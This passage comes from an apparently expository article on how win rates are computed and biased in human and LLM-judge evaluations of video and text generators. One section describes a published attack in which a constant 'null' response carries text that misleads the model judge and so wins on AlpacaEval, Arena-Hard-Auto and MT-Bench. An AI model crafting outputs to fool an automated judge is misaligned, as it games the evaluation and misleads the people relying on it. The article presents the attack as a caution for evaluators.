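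The tie share is also missing, so the win rate among non-tied comparisons can't be calculated. A 73% win rate that counts each tie as half a win means that wins exceed losses by 46 percentage points. With no ties, the win rate excluding ties would also be 73%, but if 40% of comparisons were ties, it would be 88% (53 wins and 7 losses in every 100 comparisons).

The same paper includes a smaller, better-documented study. Two raters scored the output of all four systems on 150 cases, without knowing which system made each video. LogiShot's average leads ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Guo and colleagues calculated intervals for these leads by resampling the cases. The interval for the smallest lead, over a system called StoryMem in visual consistency, started at zero. Modest leads like these are compatible with a preference rate above 70%, because a slight preference counts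 as a full win.

### Good, same or bad

In good-same-bad voting, raters call the new system's output better than the baseline's, about the same, or worse. The *TeleBoost* team chose this method so that raters wouldn't have to guess when two videos were hard to tell apart. Raters compared clips from the team's model with clips from Wan2.2, a strong open model, on one quality at a time. The clips played side by side, started together, and had the same resolution, frame rate and length.

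The team reports a win rate, a preference and a margin, which are its names for the decisive, half-credit and net win rates. Its formulas for them are sound, but the main results come without vote counts. Fortunately, two of the figures are enough to work out the share of ties. If *W* is the win rate and *T* the share of ties, then

margin = (2*W* − 1)(1 − *T*)

For overall preference, the win rate is 71.18% and the margin is 32.71 points, so *T* = 1 − 0.3271/0.4236, or about 23%. The half-credit rate should be (1 + 0.3271)/2, or 66.36%, and the team reports 66.38%. In the other rows, the calculated and reported rates also agree to within a tenth of a point. The last three columns of the table below use the same calculation.

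| Question | Win rate | Margin | Good | Same | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 58.7% | 4.4 | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Motion quality | 70.7% | 24.9 | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| Match to prompt | 77.4% | 24.1 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| Preservation of subjects | 63.3% | 8.2 | 19% | 69% | 11% |
| Overall | 71.2% | 32.7 | 55% | 23% | 22% |

The model has its highest win rate on matching the prompt, but raters saw no difference in more than half of those comparisons. This conflicts with the team's chart caption, which describes "good" votes as dominant on that question. For visual quality, three quarters of the votes were "same". Detecting a 58.7% win rate among the remaining votes with 90% power takes about 350 such votes, or about 1,400 votes in total. Without the number of votes, readers can't tell whether the lead in visual quality is real.

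The overall result is less fragile, but its precision is also unknown. A 71% win rate has an interval of about 61% to 81% with 100 votes, and 68% to 74% with 1,000.

A second study in *TeleBoost* does include the counts. It compares two training methods on 100 pairs of videos. For overall quality, the paper's own method won 34, tied 48 and lost 18, a win rate of 65% excluding ties (interval 52% to 77%). For match to the prompt, it won 27, tied 56 and lost 17, or 61% (interval 47% to 74%). *TeleBoost* describes both results as clear preferences, but only the first is statistically significant.

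### The denominators in VISTA

Do and colleagues had people compare videos from VISTA with videos from a simpler method, in which a model criticises a video and revises the prompt. They used 25 prompts for single-scene videos and 25 for multi-scene videos. Five people with experience of improving prompts marked each pair as a win or a loss for VISTA. For the single-scene prompts, the simpler method generated as many videos as VISTA. For the multi-scene prompts, the comparison used the method's original version, which had fewer videos to work with.

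The supplement to *VISTA* lists each person's win rate:

| Rater | Single scene | Multiple scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 72% |
| 2 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 64% | 60% |
| 4 | 62% | 66% |
| 5 | 66% | 62% |

With 25 win-or-loss labels, every percentage must be a multiple of 4. The rates for raters 4 and 5 are 62% and 66%, which would require 15.5 and 16.5 wins, so the procedure must have differed from the description. Perhaps these two raters could record a tie as half a win, or perhaps each rater gave 50 labels per column, for instance by seeing every pair in both orders. The ten figures in the table average exactly 66.4%, which matches the headline figure.

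The result is fairly robust. If the 250 judgments were independent, the interval would be 61% to 72%. Even if each pair's five votes carried no more information than one, it would be 53% to 80%, still above 50%. The raters also differ no more than they would by chance with so few prompts.

Raters can produce similar win rates while disagreeing about individual pairs of videos. If two people each chose VISTA 66% of the time, but independently of each other, they would give the same answer on only about 55% of pairs. To measure agreement, researchers need to compare the answers pair by pair.

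Do and colleagues also had a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare the same systems. It judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Decisive | Half-credit | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scene | 30.3% | 57.9% | 11.8% | 72% | 59% | 67.2% |
| Multiple scenes | 48.5% | 37.9% | 13.6% | 78% | 67% | 65.6% |

Averaged over the two kinds of video, VISTA's win rate under the model judge is 39% if only wins count, 63% if ties count as half a win and 76% if ties are excluded. The human figure of 66.4% falls between the last two. Both sets of ratings favor VISTA, but how close their percentages are depends on how ties are counted. VISTA's advantage was also much larger with multiple scenes in the model judge's ratings, but not in the human ratings.

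The paper's abstract reports the 66.4% from human raters alongside a model-judge win rate of "up to 60%". The 60% counts only wins and is the highest of 40 results against the various opponents. It also comes from the second round of prompt rewriting, whereas the human raters judged videos from the fifth.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the judges in *VISTA*, also criticises and selects the system's videos, so it may favour videos chosen to suit its own standards. In the supplement, two other models also judge the system's fifth-round videos against those from unedited prompts. For single scenes, counting only wins, VISTA's win rate was 45.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, 48.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 93.3% with Qwen2.5-VL.

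Three people also scored the videos from 1 to 5, and their scores show why many researchers prefer comparisons. One gave VISTA an average of 3.06 and the simpler method 2.76, while another gave them 4.44 and 4.02. Both scored VISTA higher, but the second person's average for the simpler method was far above the first person's average for VISTA.

### A human ranking that differs from VBench

VBench is an automatic benchmark that scores generated videos on sixteen qualities and combines the scores into a total. Motif Technologies' model had the highest total among the open models whose totals the company considered comparable. But *Motif-Video 2B* also reports that people preferred Wan2.1 14B, a larger model with a slightly lower total.

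| Model | VBench total | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Motif-Video 2B | 83.76 | 1,026 |
| SANA-Video | 83.71 | 915 |
| Wan2.1 14B | 83.69 | 1,115 |
| Wan2.1 1.3B | 83.31 | 1,016 |
| CogVideoX 5B | 81.91 | 852 |

The human ratings are on the Elo scale, so Wan2.1 14B's 89-point lead over Motif-Video corresponds to a 62% win rate. SANA-Video and Wan2.1 14B are only 0.02 points apart on VBench, but their human ratings imply that Wan would win 76% of the time.

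The team offers two explanations for the gap. It argues that VBench weights its sixteen qualities equally, while viewers care far more about flicker than about a missing object. VBench also gives credit for nearly correct videos, such as one in which a guitarist plays as requested but has a distorted hand.

The first explanation doesn't fit the team's own numbers. The model scored 84.59 for quality and 80.44 for meaning, and its total of 83.76 gives quality four times the weight of meaning, so flicker and other visual qualities already make up 80% of the score. The team also found that its model lost mostly because of missing or swapped subjects and ignored details, not visual flaws. The second explanation is more plausible, because people thought Wan2.1 14B followed the prompts better even though Motif-Video had beaten it by more than four points on VBench's measures of meaning.

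The human study used only 40 prompts, written by a language model. To avoid favouring any one generator, the team had the language model follow a public guide to writing video prompts, but the guide came from the makers of LTX-Video, one of the competing generators.

Raters answered two questions about each pair of videos: which one matched the text better, and which looked more coherent if they ignored the text. If all eight models were compared with each other on every prompt, there were 1,120 pairs of videos. Each pair of models would then have 40 comparisons per question, enough to reliably detect a difference only if the better model's true win rate is at least 76%. Each model's rating is more precise because it combines results against all seven opponents.

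Converting these ratings to win rates is also only approximate. The team says the total rating combines all the votes on both questions, so a model's total lead should fall between its leads on the two questions. Wan's lead over Motif-Video is 39 points for following the prompt and 54 for coherence, but 89 in total. One possible reason is that the team updated the ratings after each vote, as in chess, and stopped before they had stabilized. The team warns against drawing conclusions from small differences, and the broad finding doesn't depend on them.

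### What training does for agreement

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training makes raters more consistent. Three groups judged the same 200 pairs of videos, with five people per pair in each group. The first group consisted of experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the researchers recruited the other two themselves. The Mechanical Turk workers and one recruited group studied guidelines and worked examples for each question, while the other recruited group received only the questions.

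They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything worse.

| Question | Crowd workers and untrained recruits | Crowd workers and trained recruits | Crowd workers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.185 | 0.411 | 0.451 |
| Consistency over time | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.369 |
| Motion quality | 0.088 | 0.338 | 0.249 |
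| Match to prompt | 0.069 | 0.327 | 0.366 |
| Ethics | −0.057 | 0.100 | 0.177 |
| Personal preference | 0.167 | 0.281 | 0.297 |

Training raised agreement on every question. Trained recruits ranked the five video generators in the same order as the crowd workers, while untrained recruits did not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that trained recruits can replace paid crowd workers.

However, the crowd workers had received the same training. The experiment shows that people who learn the same criteria apply them similarly, as a study of motion or prompt-matching requires, but it doesn't show that the trained ranking is closer to what an ordinary audience would prefer. A developer who wants to measure an ordinary audience's preferences may be better off with a larger group of untrained viewers.

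Agreement between raters was modest even after training. In a two-way choice where each side wins equally often, an α of 0.28 means that two raters give the same answer 64% of the time. For such choices, α is nearly the same as the correlation ρ in the design effect. A ρ of about 0.3 is therefore realistic for video comparisons, which means that five raters per pair provide a little more information than two independent votes.

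Agreement figures from different studies are hard to compare. The two raters who scored videos for Guo and colleagues reached 0.81 on weighted kappa, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they scored videos from 1 to 5 against a detailed rubric, and weighted kappa gives partial credit when two scores are close. Agreement also tends to look higher when the videos range from very good to very bad.

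Zhang and colleagues also tested how many comparisons they could skip. Their full study compared five generators on 200 prompts, which gives ten pairs of videos per prompt and 2,000 in total. In the shorter version, raters began with 200 pairs that automatic scores suggested were close in quality. A program then estimated each generator's strength, skipped pairs whose generators were far apart in estimated strength, and stopped when the ranking had stayed the same for several batches.

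To estimate strengths, they used the Rao–Kupper model, a version of Bradley–Terry with an extra parameter for ties:

P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + θ*p*ⱼ)

Here *p* is a model's strength and θ is at least 1. Two equal models tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), so they never tie when θ = 1 and tie 30% of the time when θ = 1.86.

The raters needed an average of 1,068 pairs instead of 2,000, and the ranking came out the same. About three quarters of the skipped comparisons involved Gen2, the strongest generator, so its score became less precise. The printed counts of skipped comparisons can't be exact, because they include 230 between Gen2 and Latte, and the design had only 200 such comparisons. The method suits a study that only needs a ranking, but not one that needs a precise win rate between two particular models, because it may skip comparisons between them.

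### When disagreement is error and when it is taste

If 60% of votes go to model A, every rater might lean slightly towards A and choose it 60% of the time, or 60% of raters might always prefer A while the other 40% always prefer B. Two random raters would agree 52% of the time in either case. Only repeat judgments of the same pair by the same person can distinguish the two cases. People would repeat their own answer 52% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

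Majority voting works well if raters disagree because of noise, since the majority gets closer to their shared preference as more of them vote. But if they disagree because their tastes differ, a majority vote leaves out the 40% who would be happier with the other model.

Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, argue that much of the disagreement about creative work is a matter of taste. They asked 28 professionals from 13 countries to judge AI-made advertising images, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop apps. The 93 prompts covered three stages of a project: finding ideas, making a mock-up and refining it. For each prompt, the professionals compared four models' outputs in all six pairings and could not call a tie. They also scored each output from 1 to 5 on following the prompt, usability and visual appeal, and explained their choices.

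The professionals agreed more about how well the outputs followed the prompt than about their visual appeal. They mostly agreed on faults such as unreadable text. Once the outputs were competent, personal preference mattered more. One reviewer found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", like luxury fashion photography, and another thought it looked cheap.

Agreement also changed from stage to stage. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement about the order to 1 for identical rankings. For advertising images, W rose from 0.35 to 0.44 to 0.55 as the professionals turned to checkable matters such as typography. For web pages, W started at 0.48, fell to 0.29 and ended at 0.33. By the last stage, all four models made working pages, and people increasingly justified their choices by taste. As models improve, adding raters may therefore bring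 the win rate closer to an even split because tastes differ.

These results are good evidence that taste matters, but they don't measure how much of the disagreement it explains. Hopkins and colleagues inferred the role of taste from low agreement and written reasons, but people can give a reason for a choice they would reverse the next day. Repeated judgments by the same person would have been stronger evidence.

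In the training experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agreement between the recruits and the crowd workers rose most on how well the videos matched the prompt, by 0.26, and least on personal preference, by 0.11. Disagreement that disappears after clearer instructions probably came from confusion about the question. The disagreement that remains may come from taste, carelessness or videos that are hard to tell apart. Untrained people also agreed less about matching the prompt than about personal preference, so even a question with a checkable answer needs a clear explanation.

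Low agreement scores can also mislead because raters may agree that a model is better than its rivals without agreeing on which of its outputs are best. At the ideas stage for web pages, Claude Opus 4.6 won 80% of its comparisons, so the professionals largely agreed that it was better than its rivals. Yet α for the scores of its pages was −0.06, because they didn't agree on which of those pages were better than others. This is to be expected if the pages were similar in quality.

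Hopkins and colleagues report 5,940 pairwise judgments. With 93 prompts and six pairings per prompt, that total would require more than ten raters per prompt, but the design had five per field. Counting each comparison twice, once for each model, would explain most of the excess. The data file they released contains 3,174 comparisons, which fits five or six raters per prompt.

In one of their tables, the "win rates" of the four models in each group also add up to 100%, so an average model gets 25%, not 50%. For product video ideas, Veo 3.1 has 41.7% in this table, but 61.1% when the researchers average its head-to-head results from the same stage. Those head-to-head results are consistent with 36 judgments per match-up. Veo's best result, 63.9%, has an interval of 48% to 78% even if all 36 judgments were independent, so its position as "clear leader" is uncertain.

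### What the reports leave out

Zhang and colleagues surveyed video-generation papers and found that many human studies used fewer than 100 samples per model. Only eight papers described training for raters the researchers had recruited themselves, and only two checked whether those raters agreed. Nine described the interface raters used, and none shared its code. Many did not report the number of raters, where they came from or what they were paid.

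Developers also choose the opponent and its settings. The *Motif-Video 2B* team ran each rival with its recommended settings, which is easy to repeat but may not show the rival at its best. Guo and colleagues adapted all three rivals to give them the same inputs as LogiShot, and retrained one, but only LogiShot was designed for the task from the start. They also generated only one video per test case, so a win on any one prompt could reflect a better system or just a luckier run.

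A well-run comparison can show which outputs one group of people preferred, given a specific set of prompts and a specific question. It is much weaker evidence about other audiences or uses. Crowd votes on open websites cover more people and prompts, but researchers have less control over who votes and on which prompts.

Publishing every judgment would solve many of these problems. A file with the prompt, the two outputs, the rater's code number and the answer, including ties, would let readers calculate any of the win rates and a suitable uncertainty interval. The comparison file from Hopkins and colleagues comes close. It lists the prompt, the two models, the choice and the evaluator's field, but its description doesn't mention a code number for the evaluator. Without one, other researchers can't tell whether a split vote came from people with consistently different tastes.

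## Controlled experiments on language models as judges of text

People seldom judge the same pair of outputs twice, which makes it hard to tell what swayed them. Researchers can ask a model to judge the same pair as often as they like, keeping both answers fixed and changing one other thing, such as the order of the answers or the wording of the judge's instructions. If the verdict changes, the answers themselves can't be the reason.

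These experiments need a control because a model judge sometimes changes its verdict when nothing else has changed. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran each judge five times on the same 100 examples with the same instructions. At a temperature near zero, the scores matched 89.8% of the time, and Fleiss' κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89. At a temperature of 0.7, κ fell to 0.39, so a carelessly chosen temperature can produce differences that look like bias.

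### The order of the answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice. Both answers came from the same model, so neither should be better on average. All three judges (Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) showed strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer. The test was hard because a judge has little besides position to go on when the answers are nearly equal.

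Xu and colleagues, who studied cycles in judges' preferences, also had two judges compare each pair of models within a trio in both orders. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, order changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. Order affected GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts much less. Both judges were generally more consistent when the models differed widely in quality.

If the order of the answers is random, position bias favours neither model on average, but it pulls the win rate towards 50%. Suppose position alone decides 40 of 100 comparisons, and model A wins 40 of the other 60 (67%). A will also win about half of the 40, which brings its overall win rate to about 60%. Repeating each comparison with the order swapped identifies those 40, because the judge picks a different answer the second time. Researchers usually count these as ties.

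| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses | Decisive | Half-credit | Wins only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, random order | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Order swap, contradictions as ties | 40 | 40 | 20 | 67% | 60% | 40% |

Both rows use the same judge and answers. The half-credit rate stays at 60% because a contradiction gives each model one win out of two, which equals half a win. The other two rates move in opposite directions.

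### How many ties an order swap creates

*WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for choosing which reviews a language model reads before it summarises opinions about, say, a hotel. The chosen reviews are meant to reflect the real mix of views. Five recent language-model judges compared the resulting summaries with ones based on an ordinary search. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

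| Judge | Ties, 5 reviews per summary | Ties, 10 reviews per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 79% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 86% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 63% | 71% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46% | 46% |

Thakur and colleagues read a higher tie rate as a sign of stronger position bias. That is probably mostly right, but the judges could also declare a tie directly, so the table doesn't show how many ties came from contradictory verdicts.

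All five judges read the same summaries, so the difference in their tie rates, from 46% to 79%, comes from the judges. If only outright wins count, a judge that ties 79% of comparisons can't give any system a win rate above 21%, while one that ties 46% can give up to 54%. When two judges both picked a side, they picked the same one 85% to 100% of the time, so their win rates could differ widely even though they usually agreed on which summary was better.

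Thakur and colleagues combined the judges by requiring three of the five to agree. The table compares each of three ways of choosing five reviews with the ordinary search on 156 questions. DPP is an older method that favors variety, and the other two are part of WARP.

| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses | Decisive | Half-credit | Wins only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPP | 54 | 95 | 7 | 89% | 65% | 35% |
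| W₁ Minimizer | 51 | 97 | 8 | 86% | 64% | 33% |
| WassRank OT | 66 | 62 | 28 | 70% | 62% | 42% |

WassRank OT ranks last by decisive win rate but first when only wins count. The paper's abstract reports that the judges preferred WARP in up to 86% of decided comparisons, a figure that comes from 59 of the 156 questions.

### Separate scores and direct comparisons

Ties can also come from the form of the judge's answer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 Arena prompts one at a time, from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, so 66.5% of pairs of similar answers ended in a tie. The reference scores, which Landesberg took as the measure of quality, tied on 16.1% of pairs.

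Landesberg then used both methods on the same 7,000 pairs. With separate scores, 59.8% of the pairs tied. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, with a tie allowed, it called only 3.9% of the pairs ties. On the 3,662 pairs where its separate scores tied but the reference scores didn't, GPT-5 chose one answer 97.9% of the time. It was right in 78.5% of cases, ranging from 66.3% when the reference scores were close to 94.1% when they were far apart. The separate scores were therefore too coarse to record differences that GPT-5 could detect in most of these pairs.

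If a coin toss settles each tie, separate scoring agreed with the reference scores 60.5% of the time and direct comparison 80.6%. Both figures are higher because they include 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. The 3.9% tie rate includes only ties that GPT-5 declared, and swapping the order of the answers would probably have produced more.

Direct comparison wasn't always better than scoring answers separately. When Landesberg used it to pick the best of four answers and accounted for the number of tokens, it did worse with both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.

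### Length

To test whether judges favour long answers, the MT-Bench paper took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded them with repetition. The padding added no information, so a judge that preferred the padded version was probably reacting to its length.

With ordinary answers, length is harder to separate from quality because a longer answer may explain more. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which describes a tool for examining evaluation data, reanalyzes the MT-Bench votes. Length was strongly correlated with win rate when GPT-4 was the judge, and also when human experts were. A model judge can therefore agree with people partly because both prefer long answers, whether or not that preference is justified.

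Length became a practical problem with AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a model judge compares each model with a fixed baseline. Developers could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction based on logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form,

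P(judge prefers the model) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bL* + *c*))

where *a* is the model's advantage over the baseline, *L* is the difference in length, *b* is how strongly the judge responds to length, and *c* is the effect of the particular instruction. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, the program sets *L* to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions. The result is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

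Suppose *a* is 0.2, the extra length contributes 0.4, and *c* is zero. The predicted win rate is 64.6% with the length term and 55.0% without it. Nearly two thirds of the model's lead over 50% comes from length.

*RainbowPO* reports that correcting for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. Xu and colleagues found a larger gain with their 20 models, from 0.81 to 0.95. Replacing the single baseline with comparisons between every pair of models improved the correlation less. However, their human ranking was a version of the Arena leaderboard already adjusted for style, so a length-adjusted test was likely to match it better.

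The correction treats the whole effect of length as bias. If a model's answers are longer because they include a useful example, setting *L* to zero removes some of its real advantage. The corrected rate can still depend on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a small Llama model to obey length limits and then varied the limit. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. The answers themselves changed with the limit, so part of the six-point range may reflect real differences in quality.

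*Judging the Judges* (2026), a later study using 375 controlled pairs of answers, reports that the bias towards length varies between model families. A correction fitted to one company's judge may therefore fail with another's.

### An answer that ignores the question

A null model gives the same response to every prompt, so a sensible judge should almost never prefer it. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a constant response that reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, which also compares responses, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

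A model judge reads the answers as part of its input, so an answer can include text that misleads the judge without helping the user. Length control can't prevent this because it removes only the effect of length.

This was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't measure how much bias inflates the win rates of ordinary models. Anyone who read the constant response would notice the trick at once, but the researchers warn that someone could use a language model to write cheating responses that are harder to spot. Developers also have a commercial reason to want high win rates. Anyone relying on an automatic win rate should at least read a sample of the winning answers.

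### Changing the judge

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that wins under its own judgment may be the better model. The MT-Bench researchers had too little data, and found differences too small, to tell whether their judges favoured themselves. A later analysis in *InspectorRAGet* found that GPT-4 and the human experts agreed closely about most models, but that GPT-4 seemed to prefer its own answers slightly.

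A clearer test has two models judge the same answers, including their own and each other's. *LaoBench* (Gao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 open-ended prompts in Lao, the official language of Laos. The judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, compared each model's answers with those of the baseline, GPT-5 High, in both orders. The table shows half-credit win rates for some of the models.

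| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Qwen3-Max as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.0% | 47.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 45.5% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 45.2% | 52.8% |

Each judge rated its own model above the baseline and the other judge's model below it. Gemini led Qwen3-Max by 9 points when Gemini was the judge, but trailed by 4 when Qwen3-Max was. Gemini gained 5.4 points from judging itself and Qwen3-Max gained 7.6, both more than the sampling error.

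Changing the judge also changed the rankings of the 12 models. Qwen3-Max moved from 11th place to first when it became the judge, and Gemini moved from first to sixth. Gao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two judges, but the win rates in their table give a correlation of zero. They may have calculated the 0.83 from different data. The judges disagreed mostly about models from their own families. They ranked the five models from other companies in nearly the same order, with only Claude Opus 4.1 changing places.

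Two of the six Qwen models did slightly better with Gemini as the judge, so a bias towards the judge's own model family doesn't fully explain the pattern. Perhaps a judge favours answers written in a style like its own, and some models in a family share that style more than others. The experiment also can't show which judge was more accurate. Lao speakers agreed with the model judges on 84% of a sample of 50 prompts, but Gao and colleagues don't break this down by judge or by model.

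Gao and colleagues average the two judges' rates to reduce the bias. Gemini then has the highest overall rate, 51.5%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50.3%. But Gemini's lead depends on its own verdicts, since Qwen3-Max rated it below Claude. Leaving out each judge's verdicts on its own family would be safer, although different sets of judges would then rate different models.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

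Subasic and colleagues tested whether a judge gives the same score when its instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. For example, the judge had to decide in one version whether a reply was understandable, and in another whether it was clear and easy to comprehend. Claude 3 Opus wrote four paraphrases of each set of instructions, and people checked that they described the same task. Five judge models then used the original and all four paraphrases on tasks drawn from 12 datasets.

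Agreement was far lower between versions than between repeated runs of one version. The paper reports that κ fell from 0.89 to 0.24, though the average from its breakdown by judge and task is 0.40. Ten people who rated answers using the same paraphrases reached 0.80.

The researchers also ranked four models under each version of the instructions. The effect on the rankings varied widely by task. When the judge scored the correctness of answers to SQuAD, a set of reading questions, models changed position in 43.3% of comparisons between versions. GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to fourth. On one set of everyday dialogues, the ranking never changed.

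This was the reverse of what the individual scores would suggest, since judges were more consistent about correctness (κ = 0.47) than about the general quality of a response (κ = 0.28). One likely reason for the reversal is that the four models had closer scores on the reading questions, so small changes were enough to reorder them. The percentages are rough because there were only four models and 100 examples per task.

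The judges in this study scored one answer at a time. Prompt wording that makes a judge stricter would lower both models' scores, and much of that effect would disappear in a direct comparison. Pairwise win rates may therefore be less sensitive to wording than individual scores, but Subasic and colleagues didn't test them.

None of the five versions of the instructions was consistently best. On the three datasets with human ratings, averaging the scores from all five versions raised the correlation with human scores from 0.42–0.49 to about 0.55. Accepting only scores that more than half the versions agreed on raised it to as much as 0.63, but this rule seems to leave out the answers on which the versions disagreed most, which makes the remaining task easier.

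Thakur and colleagues also tested changing the meaning of the instructions. They first asked the judges which summary better reflected how common each opinion was, and then which covered more distinct opinions. One WARP method's share of outright wins rose from 23% to 36%, while another, W₁ Minimizer, saw its lead over DPP shrink from 8 points to 3. These shifts are reasonable, because a summary can do well on one criterion and badly on the other. But some of the smaller ones may be noise, since results on two other questions moved by up to 7 points even though their wording stayed the same.

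### Changing the baseline

Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models in turn as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all of them. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. Exact position is a strict standard, since adjacent models with almost equal win rates can easily swap positions.

The win rates also differed slightly from what a single strength score per model would predict. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which suggests the two were equally strong. GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should have won about 68% too, but it won 72%. Discrepancies like this can change the order of closely ranked models.

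GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, was less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo. It produced cycles on 21% to 23% of prompts, even when the models differed clearly in quality. Compared with assigning positions at random, judging each pair in both orders reduced cycles by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo but slightly increased them for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles. Letting it declare ties increased both.

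Gao and colleagues repeated their Lao test with Claude Opus 4.1 as the baseline instead of GPT-5 High. The win rates shifted, but the ranking stayed largely the same.

A leaderboard can avoid depending on one baseline without comparing every pair of models. Xu and colleagues matched each new model with opponents of similar strength, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. On a leaderboard of 20 models, each new model needs about five opponents instead of 19. The resulting rankings matched the human ranking almost as well as rankings from a full set of comparisons did.

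### When the ranking survives

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) provides the main evidence that judges can rank models well despite these biases. They took five tests with known answers and removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so that models had to write out their answers. Without seeing the right answer, a judge then compared two answers to the same question and chose the one it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the models' accuracy.

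With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the rank correlation with accuracy was above 0.9 on four of the five tests. The table shows the share of model pairs that the judge ranked in the wrong order. Random guessing would give about 50%. The last column shows the results for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft.

| Test | Models | Wrong order, gpt-oss-20b | Wrong order, Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 12 | 6% | 5% |
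| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 10 | 9% | 24% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 7% | 21% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 13 | 8% | 8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 20% | 42% |

SimpleQA was the exception. gpt-oss-20b itself answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly. Its comparisons still produced a better ranking than grading each answer separately as right or wrong, which put 38% of pairs in the wrong order. Comparisons beat separate grading for three of the four weak judges. But Phi-4's comparisons produced a ranking that was close to random, so a weak judge isn't always good enough.

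Remeli and Hardt also corrected for style and self-preference by adding them to the Bradley–Terry formula. With a single feature *x*, such as length, the corrected formula is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^((*s*ⱼ + *wx*ⱼ) − (*s*ᵢ + *wx*ᵢ)))

where *s* is a model's strength and *w* is how much the judge likes the feature. The corrections changed the rankings very little.

The formula also explains how a bias can change the percentages without changing the ranking. If one model usually writes longer answers, the judge's preference for length adds a fairly constant amount, *wx*, to that model's apparent strength. Suppose A is stronger than B by 0.4, which means a 60% win rate. If B writes longer answers and this adds 0.2 to its apparent strength, A's win rate falls to 55%, but A still ranks first. If it adds 0.6, A's win rate falls to 45% and B ranks first. A bias changes the ranking only when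 it favours the weaker model by more than the real difference in strength.

The models in this study covered a wide range of ability, so most real differences were large. Remeli and Hardt also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. When they put these back for the mathematics test, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose only from about 7% to 9%. In the Lao test, by contrast, all the win rates were between 44% and 55%, and a self-preference of 5 to 8 points was enough to change the ranking.

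Some features that judges like correlate with accuracy. In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't settle the choice. Yet a ranking based only on these comparisons put only 16% of model pairs in the wrong order. One reason was echo, Remeli and Hardt's term for a model failing to stop after its final answer and repeating itself. Less accurate models did this more often, and judges disliked it.

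To confirm the cause, Remeli and Hardt took 500 pairs without echo and added repeated text to one answer in each. The judge, OpenAI's o3, originally chose answer A 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when A had the added text and rose to 81% when B had it. They found no significant effect on pairs where exactly one answer was correct, but that test used only 108 pairs, and its 95% interval includes effects as large as 21 percentage points.

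Remeli and Hardt call it an open question whether the result carries over to poems, advice or other work with no correct answer. A judge can check the reasoning in a mathematical answer, but its verdict on a poem depends only on its preferences, and people's preferences differ too. Researchers can compare the judge's ranking with a human one, but the two could agree simply because both favor long answers.

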